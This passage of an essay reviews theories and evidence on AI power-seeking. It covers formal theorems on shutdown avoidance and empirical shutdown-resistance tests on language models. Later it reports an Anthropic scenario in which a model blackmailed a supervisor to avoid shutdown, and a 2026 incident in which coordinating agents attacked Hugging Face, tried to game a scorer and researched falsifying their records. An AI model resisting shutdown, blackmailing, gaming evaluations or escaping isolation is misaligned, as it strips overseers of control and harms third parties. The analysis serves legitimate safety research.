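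### From three outcomes to a general theorem

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, the standard model for AI systems that learn from rewards. An agent moves through a finite set of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, represents the agent's patience, so a reward that arrives one step later counts γ times as much. They define the power of a state *s* by how well an agent could do from there, on average, across many reward functions *R*:

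Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of (V(*s*) − R(*s*))

V(*s*) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get from *s*. Subtracting R(*s*) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't affect. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, and a state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3. This 2/3 is an average reward, whereas the two thirds in the smallest case was a share of agents.

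Turner and colleagues describe what "most" agents would do without choosing a probability distribution over reward functions. They take any reward function and consider every way of assigning its numbers to the states. If the rewards for A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0 in some order, the second action is better in two of the three arrangements and the first action is better in one. If the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, the second action is better in one arrangement and the two actions tie in the other two.

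The general theorem uses the same idea. Suppose the futures open to an agent after one action include a copy of those open after another, so that swapping the labels of some states turns each future in the smaller set into one in the larger set. If an arrangement of rewards favours the action with fewer futures, swapping the rewards of those same states produces one that favours the action with more. The action with more futures is therefore better in at least as many arrangements as the other. The theorem also requires that the agent can reach these futures only through the two actions.

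Few environments have exactly the right symmetry, so Turner and colleagues prove another version for completely patient agents, which care only about their long-run average reward. Shutdown is a single state the agent can never leave. If there are at least two other states where the agent could stay for good, avoiding shutdown is better in most arrangements. For the same reason, in a Pac-Man position where going left means death, going right is better under most reward functions, even though most of them are very different from the game's real scoring. Less patient agents may behave differently. An agent with a discount rate of zero cares only about the next state, so having more options later makes no difference.

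More power doesn't always attract more agents, even patient ones. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a counterexample in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3, but only a third of agents do best with the first. The same numbers arise in an invented example where a long road leads to three towns and a short road leads to two of them. If each town is equally likely to be an agent's favourite, and agents prefer to arrive sooner, only the third whose favourite is the extra town take the long road.

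The theorems cover agents that always act optimally in environments with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. They also give every arrangement of rewards equal weight. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, but they only conjecture that patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. According to Tarsney, Thorstad concludes in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that such theorems provide no strong support for worries about an AI catastrophe.

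### Goals that fit the training

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the requirement that agents act optimally in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They showed that similar tendencies arise in any decision procedure that is "retargetable", which roughly means that changing its parameters can redirect it to other outcomes. But developers train AI systems towards particular behaviour, so a count over all possible goals could still be misleading.

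*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore counts only goals that fit the training. A reward function fits if every action the agent took in training was optimal under it. Such a function can assign any reward to states the agent never visited. The paper then considers the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or continue to other states that are also new to it.

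Suppose one of the goals in the set makes shutting down the best choice. The agent could instead go to any of *n* states that it can keep revisiting, collecting a reward on each visit. It collects the shutdown reward only once, so that reward must be higher than the reward for any of the *n* states. If we swap the shutdown reward with the reward for one of these states, the new goal still fits the training, because the agent never visited either state during training. Under the new goal, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown, since it can collect the higher reward repeatedly.

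There are *n* possible swaps, and each gives a different goal. No two goals that favour shutdown lead to the same new goal, so for every goal that favours shutdown, at least *n* favour avoiding it. If the agent's goal is equally likely to be any in the set, the agent avoids shutdown with probability at least *n*/(*n* + 1). With four such states, this minimum is 80%.

This argument requires a patient agent, because the discounted future visits to a state must be worth more than a single immediate visit. If an agent takes ten steps to reach a state and can then stay there, its visits are worth γ⁹/(1 − γ) immediate visits, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.9, this is about 3.9, and the argument works. When γ is 0.5, it is about 0.004, so the swap might not change the agent's choice.

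Krakovna and Kramar make three other simplifying assumptions: the agent learns a goal in training, it cannot get from the new situation back to any state from its training, and no reward is negative. The last assumption matters because an agent that expected only bad outcomes from continuing to run might prefer to be shut down.

The equal weights are harder to defend. Training usually teaches a system something about how to treat unfamiliar situations. For example, a few extra levels taught the CoinRun program to go for the coin. A system that learned to accept shutdown in thousands of training situations might also accept it in a new one, even though the formal model treats the new shutdown state's reward as unconstrained. The theorem shows that good behaviour in training does not by itself remove the incentive to avoid shutdown. To turn *n*/(*n* + 1) into a forecast, researchers would need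 to know how strongly training favours each of the remaining goals.

### What random desires favour

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, has random desires. He assigns each complete way the world could turn out a number for how much Sia likes it. Before we know anything about Sia, we expect the same number for every world, and the actual number is as likely to be a given distance above that value as the same distance below it. We can't infer how much she likes one world from how much she likes another. Because a world includes everything that happens, Sia can care about how a result came about as well as the result itself.

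If Sia has only two plans to choose from, she is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, she is slightly more likely to choose the one that leaves least to chance. The expected utility of an uncertain plan is an average over many outcomes, and the good ones partly cancel the bad, so the plan is less likely to be either the best or the worst.

If Sia's utilities for all worlds follow the same bell curve, the spread in a plan's expected utility is proportional to √(ΣP(*W*)²), where P(*W*) is the probability that the plan leads to world *W*. This quantity is 1 for a plan with one certain outcome and 1/2 for a plan with four equally likely outcomes. If Sia has one certain plan and two four-outcome plans, she chooses the certain plan about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. In Gallow's illustration, the three probabilities are 38%, 33% and 29%. He also proves that in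 a choice between three actions, each has at least a 25% chance of being chosen. None can therefore exceed 50%, so this bias toward more predictable plans could never make a forecaster confident.

Sia is also biased towards keeping her desires in at least some decisions. Suppose that she can choose between *a* and *b* with her present desires, or change her desires so that she will later choose *a*. Keeping them lets her pick whichever of two worlds she likes better, while changing them leads only to the world in which she changed and then took *a*. This matches the smallest case of Turner's theorem. If how much she values each of the three worlds is drawn independently from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two thirds of the time.

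The remaining bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered ten prizes, one per day in a known order, and each day can take the prize or wait for the next. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, she has a 90% chance of waiting on the first day. This bias can be strong, but Gallow denies that it is a bias towards survival or power. In his example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Most of her possible plans begin with roulette, so she is more likely to risk her life than to play safe. However, the example is unusual because the safe option leaves her nothing more to decide. In most situations, an agent that stays alive still has choices to make.

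Gallow gives further reasons for finding no general bias towards power or resources. New technology and greater intelligence can make Sia's future less predictable, which counts against pursuing them. Getting rid of people might remove a threat, but it might also leave Sia with fewer decisions, since other agents often force decisions on her. Extra options also take time to consider and can provoke envy. Finally, something can be more likely than an alternative and still be unlikely. If asked for a number between one and a billion, Gallow is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either.

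A commenter on a draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* objected that most agents with random goals would improve their technology early and use the extra control later. Gallow replied that two biases compete. Having more plans that begin with technology makes it a more likely first step, but these plans may leave more to chance, which would make it less likely. He did not know which effect would be stronger, and was confident only that Sia is equally likely to prefer either plan in any pair. The commenter answered that comparing whole plans hides what they have in common. If 99 of Sia's 100 plans begin with improving her technology, she might be equally likely to prefer either plan in any pair and still have a 99% chance of improving her technology first.

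The commenter also proposed a case in which neither bias applies. An agent can either make a long series of small changes to the world or use its first step to improve its technology and then make larger changes. Either way, it has the same number of actions and nothing is left to chance. If the utility of each complete history is independent of the others, as Gallow assumes, improving the technology is no more likely to be the best first step than any other. But suppose the agent cares only about moving an object as far as possible in some direction. It can move the object 100 metres in 100 one-metre steps, or it can spend the first step on a tool that makes the other 99 steps ten times longer and move the object 990 metres. The agent will want the tool whichever direction it prefers.

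Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether an agent assigns similar utilities to similar outcomes. Another commenter thought it odd to treat the utilities of two worlds as unrelated when the worlds share many features. Under most goals that people can describe, similar outcomes do have similar value. An agent that wants paperclips will value 999,999 nearly as much as a million, and won't care which of two identical factories made them. Gallow's random desires would usually lack this pattern. They are a fair model of complete ignorance, but perhaps a poor model of the goals a trained system would have.

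### Power as a set of available lotteries

Tarsney looks for a version of the thesis that depends less on particular environments than the earlier theorems do. He represents an agent's situation as a decision tree, in which some branches depend on the agent's choices and others on chance. Each strategy leads to a lottery over final outcomes, and an agent has more power when it can bring about more of these lotteries.

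Tarsney then defines a random agent, which maximises expected utility and whose utilities come from an unknown distribution. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike, give some probability to every range of possible utilities, and give zero probability to agents that value all outcomes equally. Utilities for different outcomes need not be independent. He proves four positive results about a random agent's choice between two positions. Each result makes "more lotteries" precise in a different way.

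| Proposition | What the more powerful position offers | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every lottery the other position offers, and more | More than half the time |
| 2 | Lotteries that go beyond the other position's in every direction | With probability 1 |
| 3 | Every lottery in a relabelled copy of the other position, and more | At least half the time |
| 4 | Lotteries that go beyond a relabelled copy of the other position in every direction | More than half the time |

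In Proposition 1, an agent picks between a position that leads only to A and one that lets it choose A or B. If we ignore ties in utility, half of random agents prefer B and pick the second position. The other half prefer A, which they can get from either position, and pick one at random. So 75% of the agents pick the second position.

For Proposition 2, suppose there are three outcomes. In a weak position, the agent can raise the probability of any one of them to 0.4, leaving 0.3 for each of the others. In a strong position, it can raise any one to 0.6, leaving 0.2 for each of the others. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all the outcomes does better in the strong position. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 would even risk getting nothing to move there. If the probability of getting nothing is *p*, moving has an expected value of 0.6 × (1 − *p*), which is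 more than 0.4 when *p* is below one third.

In Propositions 3 and 4, the more powerful position must offer the same range of control as the other, as B and C do when compared with A, but it can offer that control over different outcomes. Allowing different outcomes weakens the forecast, because an agent may care a great deal about which outcomes it controls. In Tarsney's example for Proposition 3, one option gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other lets the agent choose between probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second option offers more lotteries, but only the half of random agents that prefer outcome 2 to outcome 1 would choose it.

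Tarsney uses these results to support parts of Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent can no longer influence anything, so it faces a single lottery. If a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, survival gives it that option and others. Free information never reduces an agent's options, because the agent can always ignore it. Money, energy and computing power fit Proposition 2 if they raise the chance of success at any goal. Tarsney admits that this last case is quite heavily idealised.

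Gallow would question the claim that a surviving agent can get the same lottery as a destroyed one by doing nothing. If Sia cares whether she is idle or destroyed, these are different outcomes for her, and neither set of lotteries contains the other. Tarsney's results apply more directly to agents that care about what happens in the world and not about how it came about. Even for these agents, he expects Propositions 1 and 2 to apply exactly to few real choices, because most choices open some possibilities and close others.

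### Why no single scale of power predicts every choice

Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no single scale of power can rank every position so that random agents always tend to choose the higher one. Suppose an agent facing four possible outcomes must choose between two kinds of control. It can remove one outcome, leaving each of the other three with a probability of 1/3, or it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6.

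An agent that dislikes only one outcome values it at 0 and the others at 1. Removing that outcome gives the agent an expected utility of 1, while boosting one of the others gives it 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome values it at 1 and the others at 0, so it gets 1/3 from removing a bad outcome and 1/2 from boosting the good one.

| Agent | Utilities | Remove the worst outcome | Boost the best outcome |
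|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes only one outcome | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes only one outcome | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Has evenly spaced utilities | 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Suppose nearly all agents dislike only one outcome, and each outcome is equally likely to be the one a given agent dislikes. Almost all of them will choose the power to remove. If nearly all agents instead like only one outcome, almost all will choose the power to boost. Both populations treat the four outcomes alike and can include a few agents with every other kind of goal, so both meet Tarsney's conditions. A scale that ranked either power above the other would therefore be wrong about one of these populations.

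A more sophisticated measure of power doesn't solve the problem. Tarsney considers averaging, over every set of outcomes, the highest probability the agent could give to that set. The power to remove scores higher on sets of three outcomes (1 against 5/6), while the power to boost scores higher on single outcomes (1/2 against 1/3). These differences cancel, so both powers score about 0.65. Yet nearly all agents in one population would choose to remove, and nearly all in the other would choose to boost.

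To predict the choice, a forecaster needs to know whether most agents would be easy or hard to please. If an agent's best outcome has utility 1 and its worst has utility 0, the agent chooses to remove when its utilities for the two middle outcomes add up to more than 1. The forecaster needs to know much less than the agent's full goal, but still needs evidence about how the agent acquired its goals.

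### When near-absolute power is within reach

The problem disappears if an agent can get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Both kinds of agent could then give themselves a utility of 1, the highest possible. Real agents will probably never have absolute power, but nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive, because expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence is a better guide to behaviour if future AI systems have a good chance of getting nearly absolute power.

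Whether an agent seeks absolute power still depends on its chance of success. Suppose that each of the four outcomes has a 25% probability if the agent does nothing, and that a failed attempt to gain absolute power leads to its worst outcome. An agent that likes only one outcome has a 25% chance of getting it by doing nothing, so it will attempt to gain power if its chance of success is above 25%. An agent that dislikes only one outcome has a 75% chance of avoiding it by doing nothing, so it needs a chance of success above 75%. Both agents would try if the chance were 90%, but only the first would try if it were 50%.

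Tarsney contrasts this with a world like the present one, in which many agents have comparable power and even the strongest cannot hope to control everything. An agent that succeeds in seeking power there gains less of it. If success only let the agent raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, the agent that likes one outcome would need a 50% chance of success to justify seeking power, and the agent that dislikes one would need 90%. Seeking power in such a world also carries great risks and may rule out other things an agent values, such as a quiet private life. Bostrom similarly says that the presence of other powerful agents complicates the reasons for acquiring resources in ways nobody fully understands.

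We could correctly predict that an agent will seek power and still not know whether it will take power from people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any toppings another suggests. By his definition, each has absolute power over the order, and none has taken it from the others. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way. Neither Tarsney nor Turner and colleagues have proved when an agent that seeks power will also disempower others.

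Tarsney also doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be random or nearly random. Training might give them a strong dislike of seeking power, or goals that would make any power they gained harmless. If we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, he sees no reason to think it more likely to dislike power than to be attracted to it, so the general tendency to seek power could still hold. But he points out that an agent with a strong enough dislike might refuse power even when it would help with everything else the agent wants.

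## Whether AI systems pursue those subgoals

An agent can recognise that power would help it and still not seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: many kinds of intelligent agent are likely to pursue those things.
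- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: many kinds of intelligent agent are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

In 2012, Bostrom asserted the first claim and inferred the second from it. Thorstad uses a bank robbery to show how that inference can fail. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. The third claim is about how far an agent would go. Thorstad does pursue money, in the form of a monthly salary. Far fewer people would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to control the world, partly because most people don't find the prospect appealing.

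### How little an agent would have to care about people

Thorstad would not be surprised if AI systems were misaligned to some degree, meaning they had goals people don't want them to have. A system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. To disempower humanity, an agent would need a much worse fault. It might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, which Thorstad calls catastrophic underweighting. Or it might value something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs that harm, which he calls rapid swamping.

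An invented example shows the difference. Suppose an agent's utility is its success at a task minus *w* times the harm it does to people, and seizing power would add 50 units of success and do 1,000 units of harm. The agent seizes power only if 50 is more than 1,000*w*, so *w* must be below 0.05, which underweights harm. If seizing power added 5,000 units instead, even an agent with a *w* of 1 would do it, because the added success would outweigh the harm.

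One reason to expect such agents is that developers may reward the wrong thing. Thorstad cites a program that was rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes, and learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, imagines a superintelligence whose goal is to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and which gives everyone tumours to speed up its trials.

Thorstad answers that this kind of disaster is easy to imagine if developers have to reduce a goal to a simple formula, but that language models understand much more of what people mean. He gave GPT-4o the cancer goal and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. It answered that it would not, because its aim would be to save lives without causing needless harm. He makes the same point about a program that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests, since any current language model can explain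 why that would be a mistake. These answers are good evidence that a model can tell which plans people would reject, but weaker evidence about what it would do during a long task, because a system can recognise that an action is wrong and take it anyway.

He also denies that the theorems on power support the third claim. Turner and colleagues' result depends on shutdown being a single state, while an agent that keeps running can reach many. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that agents would tend to go there. A sophisticated agent would presumably notice that the states in Dreamland are much alike and treat them as it would treat shutdown. If so, we can't predict much about what the agent will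 do by counting states.

A defender of the theorem can reply that an agent that keeps running can bring about outcomes that really differ, so counting them is reasonable.

Thorstad's other objection is that the result of rearranging an agent's values is little evidence of the values it is likely to have. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would turn him into a robber, but he could not easily have ended up with those values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options raises the share of possible arrangements that rank a crime first from half to three quarters, but it makes him no more likely to commit one. He expects a superintelligence with reasonable training data and some capacity for moral learning to be similarly reliable.

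The examples of the bank and the old lady show that values can stop an agent from taking something useful. But Thorstad already has those values, while an AI system would have to get them from training. He may also be asking for more than the argument about catastrophe needs. Carlsmith's version, which Thorstad quotes, requires only that *some* misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways. If each of 100 independently trained systems had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A hundred copies of one system would probably share its values, so the chance that at least one of them would seek power could stay close to 1%. The chance of a system gaining power would be lower than these figures if, as may well happen, some systems that seek it fail.

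### What Omohundro had to assume

Researchers questioned the step from "useful" to "likely" before today's language models existed. *AI prediction case study 5*, part of a 2014 analysis by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, divided Omohundro's thesis about AI drives into a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that a generic AI design *could* develop the drives, which they considered nearly certain. Omohundro had described a chess computer whose only goal is to play well. Consistent with its programming, it improves itself, protects itself and acquires resources because each of these makes it better at chess.

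The strong claim is that a generic design would very likely develop the drives. Armstrong and his co-authors checked this claim against human behavior. If an AI system could have any motive that a human can have, humans should show the drives too, and many don't. Some reject high-powered careers or give up mental ability for other pleasures. The Puritan John Cotton warned that learning made people fitter to act for Satan.

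A reader objected that giving up an instrumental good for a final one is no counterexample, since people who spend their savings on a trip to Tahiti still had a reason to save. The reader also argued that short lives and the cost of learning limit how much self-improvement is worth to a human, and that few AI systems would face those limits. Both points are fair, but they defend only the claim that the drives are useful. They also show that an agent may stop at a moderate amount of saving or self-improvement, and a forecast of its behavior depends on where it stops.

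Armstrong and his co-authors list the assumptions behind the strong claim. One is that either superintelligent AI systems would have different motives from a large part of humanity, or humans would also develop the drives if they became superintelligent. Another is that the benefits of becoming an expected-utility maximiser outweigh the drawbacks. Besides the doubts about exploitation covered earlier, they see a danger in the change itself, because a maximiser will sacrifice anything its utility function leaves out. An agent that doesn't fully understand its own values might therefore decide that becoming one is too risky.

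The thesis also assumes that realistic AI agents are similar enough for one generalisation to cover almost all of them, and that their drives are strong enough for them to sacrifice everything else. The second assumption is close to Thorstad's third claim. *AI prediction case study 5* treats both as fairly reasonable, on the grounds that human morality would be hard to encode in a computer and that most proposed AI goals were very simple. These reasons are weaker for language models, which learn from human writing and don't start from a short formula.

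Even so, Armstrong and his co-authors defended Omohundro's model as a useful idealisation. Economists' supply and demand curves are helpful even though they describe simplified people. Similarly, the designers of an AI system could start from Omohundro's simplified agent and explain how and why their system would behave differently. That is a sensible way to check a design, but it doesn't show how likely an unchecked system is to behave like the model.

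### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Researchers can now test language models for one of the subgoals, avoiding shutdown. Early tests used questionnaires. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues reported in 2023 that larger models expressed stronger preferences for keeping their goals, and that models with more training on human feedback expressed more desire to avoid shutdown. A model may not act as it answers, so later tests gave models a task and a way to interfere with being shut down.

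Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had thirteen leading models solve a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch each new problem. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would start a script that shut the model down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

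When Palisade then changed the prompt to tell models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the prompt explained that models should comply even if it interrupted their task, Grok 4's rate was still 67%. It dropped to 2% only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

Thorstad accepts that this is some evidence of resistance, but little evidence that models would resist when they were about to cause a catastrophe. Nothing harmful was at stake, it was a single study of a single task, and the resistance that persisted came mostly from Grok 4. How serious the result looks depends on whether the models were given an instruction about shutdown. Without one, the three most capable models resisted almost every time, as a theory of instrumental goals predicts. A one-sentence instruction stopped nearly all of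 this resistance in two of the three, which is evidence against a theory on which the urge to survive overrides instructions.

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind looked for the cause. They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five versions. They counted the model as complying only if it ran the command immediately after the warning.

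| Version of the test | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority, and to keep running the command | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the task is finished | 100% |

Gemini met the strict definition in 7% of runs, but not all of the other runs involved sabotage. It often tried to submit its answers early, save its work or read the shutdown script, which also failed the definition. Palisade's figures count only successful resistance, so the two sets of percentages aren't comparable.

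Rajamanoharan and Nanda also ran the last three versions on o3 and o4-mini, 500 times each, and the models complied every time. With no failures in 1,000 runs, a true failure rate above about 0.3% is unlikely, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. For 500 runs, the limit is 0.6%. These limits apply only to the exact wording they used. Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than theirs in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's environment, and they expect that resistance could return if someone modified the environment.

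The result has two further limits. The successful prompt both gave shutdown priority and told the model to keep running the command. Gemini had sometimes stopped acting altogether because it treated this as the way to accept a shutdown, so part of the improvement may come from correcting that mistake. The three models also did not include Grok 4, which had resisted shutdown the most in Palisade's test.

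### Unclear instructions, role-play or training

Unclear instructions can explain why a model hesitates between two orders, but not why it so often chooses the maths problems over the shutdown. Training models to complete tasks might explain that preference. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after the advance instruction, its written reasoning included a need to finish the main task or avoid losing its progress. It complied every time after it submitted its answers. Palisade's researchers also think that something like a drive to complete tasks accounts for much of the behaviour, and say they never attributed it to a general wish to survive.

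A model might also be treating the situation as a puzzle. Gemini did not comply in some runs. In 33% of those without an advance instruction and 89% of those with one, its reasoning suggested that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge.

A commenter doubted that the original instructions were very ambiguous, arguing that someone taking a maths quiz who had been told to let anyone take their pen wouldn't hide it. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that an escape room was a closer comparison, because if a voice there announced that taking the key to the next door would end the game early, many players would assume the announcement was part of the game. But Gemini expressed such a suspicion in only 33% of the runs that failed without an advance instruction, which suggests that role-play doesn't fully explain the resistance. Showing that the suspicion causes the resistance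 would also require knowing how often it appears in runs where the model complies.

A survival drive would produce different behavior from all of these. A model that valued its own survival should resist shutdown even after the task is finished, and resist more when it faces permanent replacement. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini did neither. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that any wish to survive is much weaker than these models' tendency to follow instructions, and that results in this environment are too noisy to reveal a mild one.

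The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic's study *Agentic Misalignment*. As Thorstad describes it, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. A commenter on the DeepMind post raised a further version, in which Anthropic gave the models no explicit goal and said that the replacement would share their goals. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail.

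Finishing an assigned task cannot easily explain that result, and neither can goal preservation, since the replacement would have pursued the same goals. Some models reasoned that they had been good for the company, so shutting them down must be bad. Some distrusted the claim that the new system had the same priorities, and some simply cited the importance of self-preservation or invented an ethical rule that allowed it. Anthropic could not tell how much of the behavior came from a desire to survive, how much from bad reasoning about the company's interests and how much from suspicion of the set-up. Role-play is also a plausible explanation, because the scenario's 5 p.m. deadline and secret affair make it easy to guess how such a story would end.

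Instructions helped less in this study. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, a forum post about the two sets of experiments, notes that blackmail continued even after Anthropic added explicit safety warnings to the prompts. DeepMind's prompt, by contrast, named the exact behaviour it was meant to prevent. A commenter guessed that a general instruction to obey the user's intent would not have stopped the shutdown avoidance either. One of the researchers agreed, but thought the instruction would have failed because the model couldn't tell what the user intended in such a strange situation.

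In one 2026 study, models decide whether to replace a piece of software, and the same model is sometimes cast as the software facing replacement and sometimes as the proposed successor. A model that judged only the merits should recommend the same software in both roles, while one biased towards itself would change its answer. A second 2026 study, by Potter and colleagues, examines cases in which models act to preserve a *different* model, which a wish for one's own survival would not explain. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, also from 2026, gives a small model a simple choice between KEEP and STOP, and cautions that choosing KEEP doesn't demonstrate a motive to survive.

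### Does it matter whose goal it is?

The discussion under the DeepMind post turned into an argument about what instrumental convergence predicts. One of the researchers distinguished a narrow form from a general one. In the narrow form, a model avoids shutdown because shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task. In the general form, training has made the model protect itself whenever it has the choice. He thought that instruction-following and the narrow form explained everything in the experiment, and he no longer considered the experiment evidence for the general form.

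A critic replied that the theory claims only the narrow form and doesn't need a separate urge to survive. Even if a model's goals last no longer than a conversation, it will tend to avoid shutdown in every session if it works out each time that staying switched on would help with its current task. He also expected the tendency to get stronger, because developers select models for performance on long tasks, and a model that ignored useful subgoals would perform badly on most of them.

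The researcher accepted much of this but thought it mattered enormously whether a goal came from the prompt. If it did, developers could write in plain language that certain limits take priority over everything else, and a more capable model would understand those limits better. If training had given the model a goal of its own, adding a sentence to the prompt might have no effect.

The critic is right about what the theory says. The tests support him on Goal Pursuit, because models sought a subgoal no one had assigned, for the reason Omohundro gave. The researcher's distinction matters more for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, since a subgoal that disappears when someone adds a sentence is unlikely to lead to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Another commenter proposed replacing the maths task with a goal instilled by further training, to find out which kind of goal a model has. The model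 would then have no conflicting instruction to confuse it. One of the post's authors expected stronger resistance in that experiment.

### Agents that went beyond their tasks in 2026

Real incidents have since added to the evidence from simulations. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents on overreach (how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended) and deceptiveness (how much it did to avoid detection).

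The most discussed case took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test in which each was supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Early on, OpenAI said the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could get it to pass them anyway.

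*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, lists the reasons the agents gave in their written reasoning. The most common was learning about the scorer in order to trick it. Others included finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials. Information and resources are both on Bostrom's list of subgoals, and these agents pursued them as means to a passing score, although nobody had asked them to acquire either from Hugging Face.

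But some agents put other agents' passing scores ahead of their own. They ran experiments likely to ruin their chances at their own task, because the results would help the rest. Agents acting as recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to take such risks. Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that agents often wanted to help their peers or make the "swarm" more capable, even when their own task gained nothing.

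An agent that cared only about its assigned task would not have behaved like this. Neither would one that valued its own survival, since several volunteers ended their runs early. Perhaps the agents' goal was for any one of them to beat the scorer, in which case they fit Bostrom's exception for software that has copies. They may also have learned a habit of cooperating from training or from human writing, with little calculation involved. The agents' messages contain some signs of a general wish to make the group more capable, which would be closer to a pursuit of power. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents wanted the added capability mostly for cheating on the test.

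Their deception had a similarly limited target. Agents did extensive research on falsifying the records of their own actions, and in the cases METR saw, their written reasoning about this was always about fooling the scorer. Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Even without that motive, falsified records could be dangerous, because they could mislead the people who later review an incident.

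The incident weakens Thorstad's argument from moral understanding. He had inferred from GPT-4o's answers that language models are much less likely to pursue a badly chosen goal at everyone else's expense. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway because they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly took part.

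That 90% is not a rate for AI agents in general. The investigators analysed only agents that had used the message board, and most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched never did. The main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI calls "highly persistent", while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The investigators also had to delegate much of their reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. METR did not examine the questions that matter most to a forecaster, which are how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

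Cotra draws a much more alarming conclusion than the report does. She thinks the incident is more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She also thinks another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation and ambition could lead agents to try to maintain a hidden group of copies inside an AI company. A commenter suggested the simpler explanation that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped.

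The commenter's reading fits most of what the agents wrote, although it doesn't account for those that sacrificed their own attempts. It is also less reassuring than it may sound, since Omohundro's chess computer was only trying to play chess. To help separate the two views, researchers could give similar agents a passing score while they still had access to other systems, and see whether they stopped. Gemini accepted shutdown after it had handed in its answers. If agents kept gathering access after they had passed, the assigned task could no longer explain why.

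### The forecast that fits this evidence

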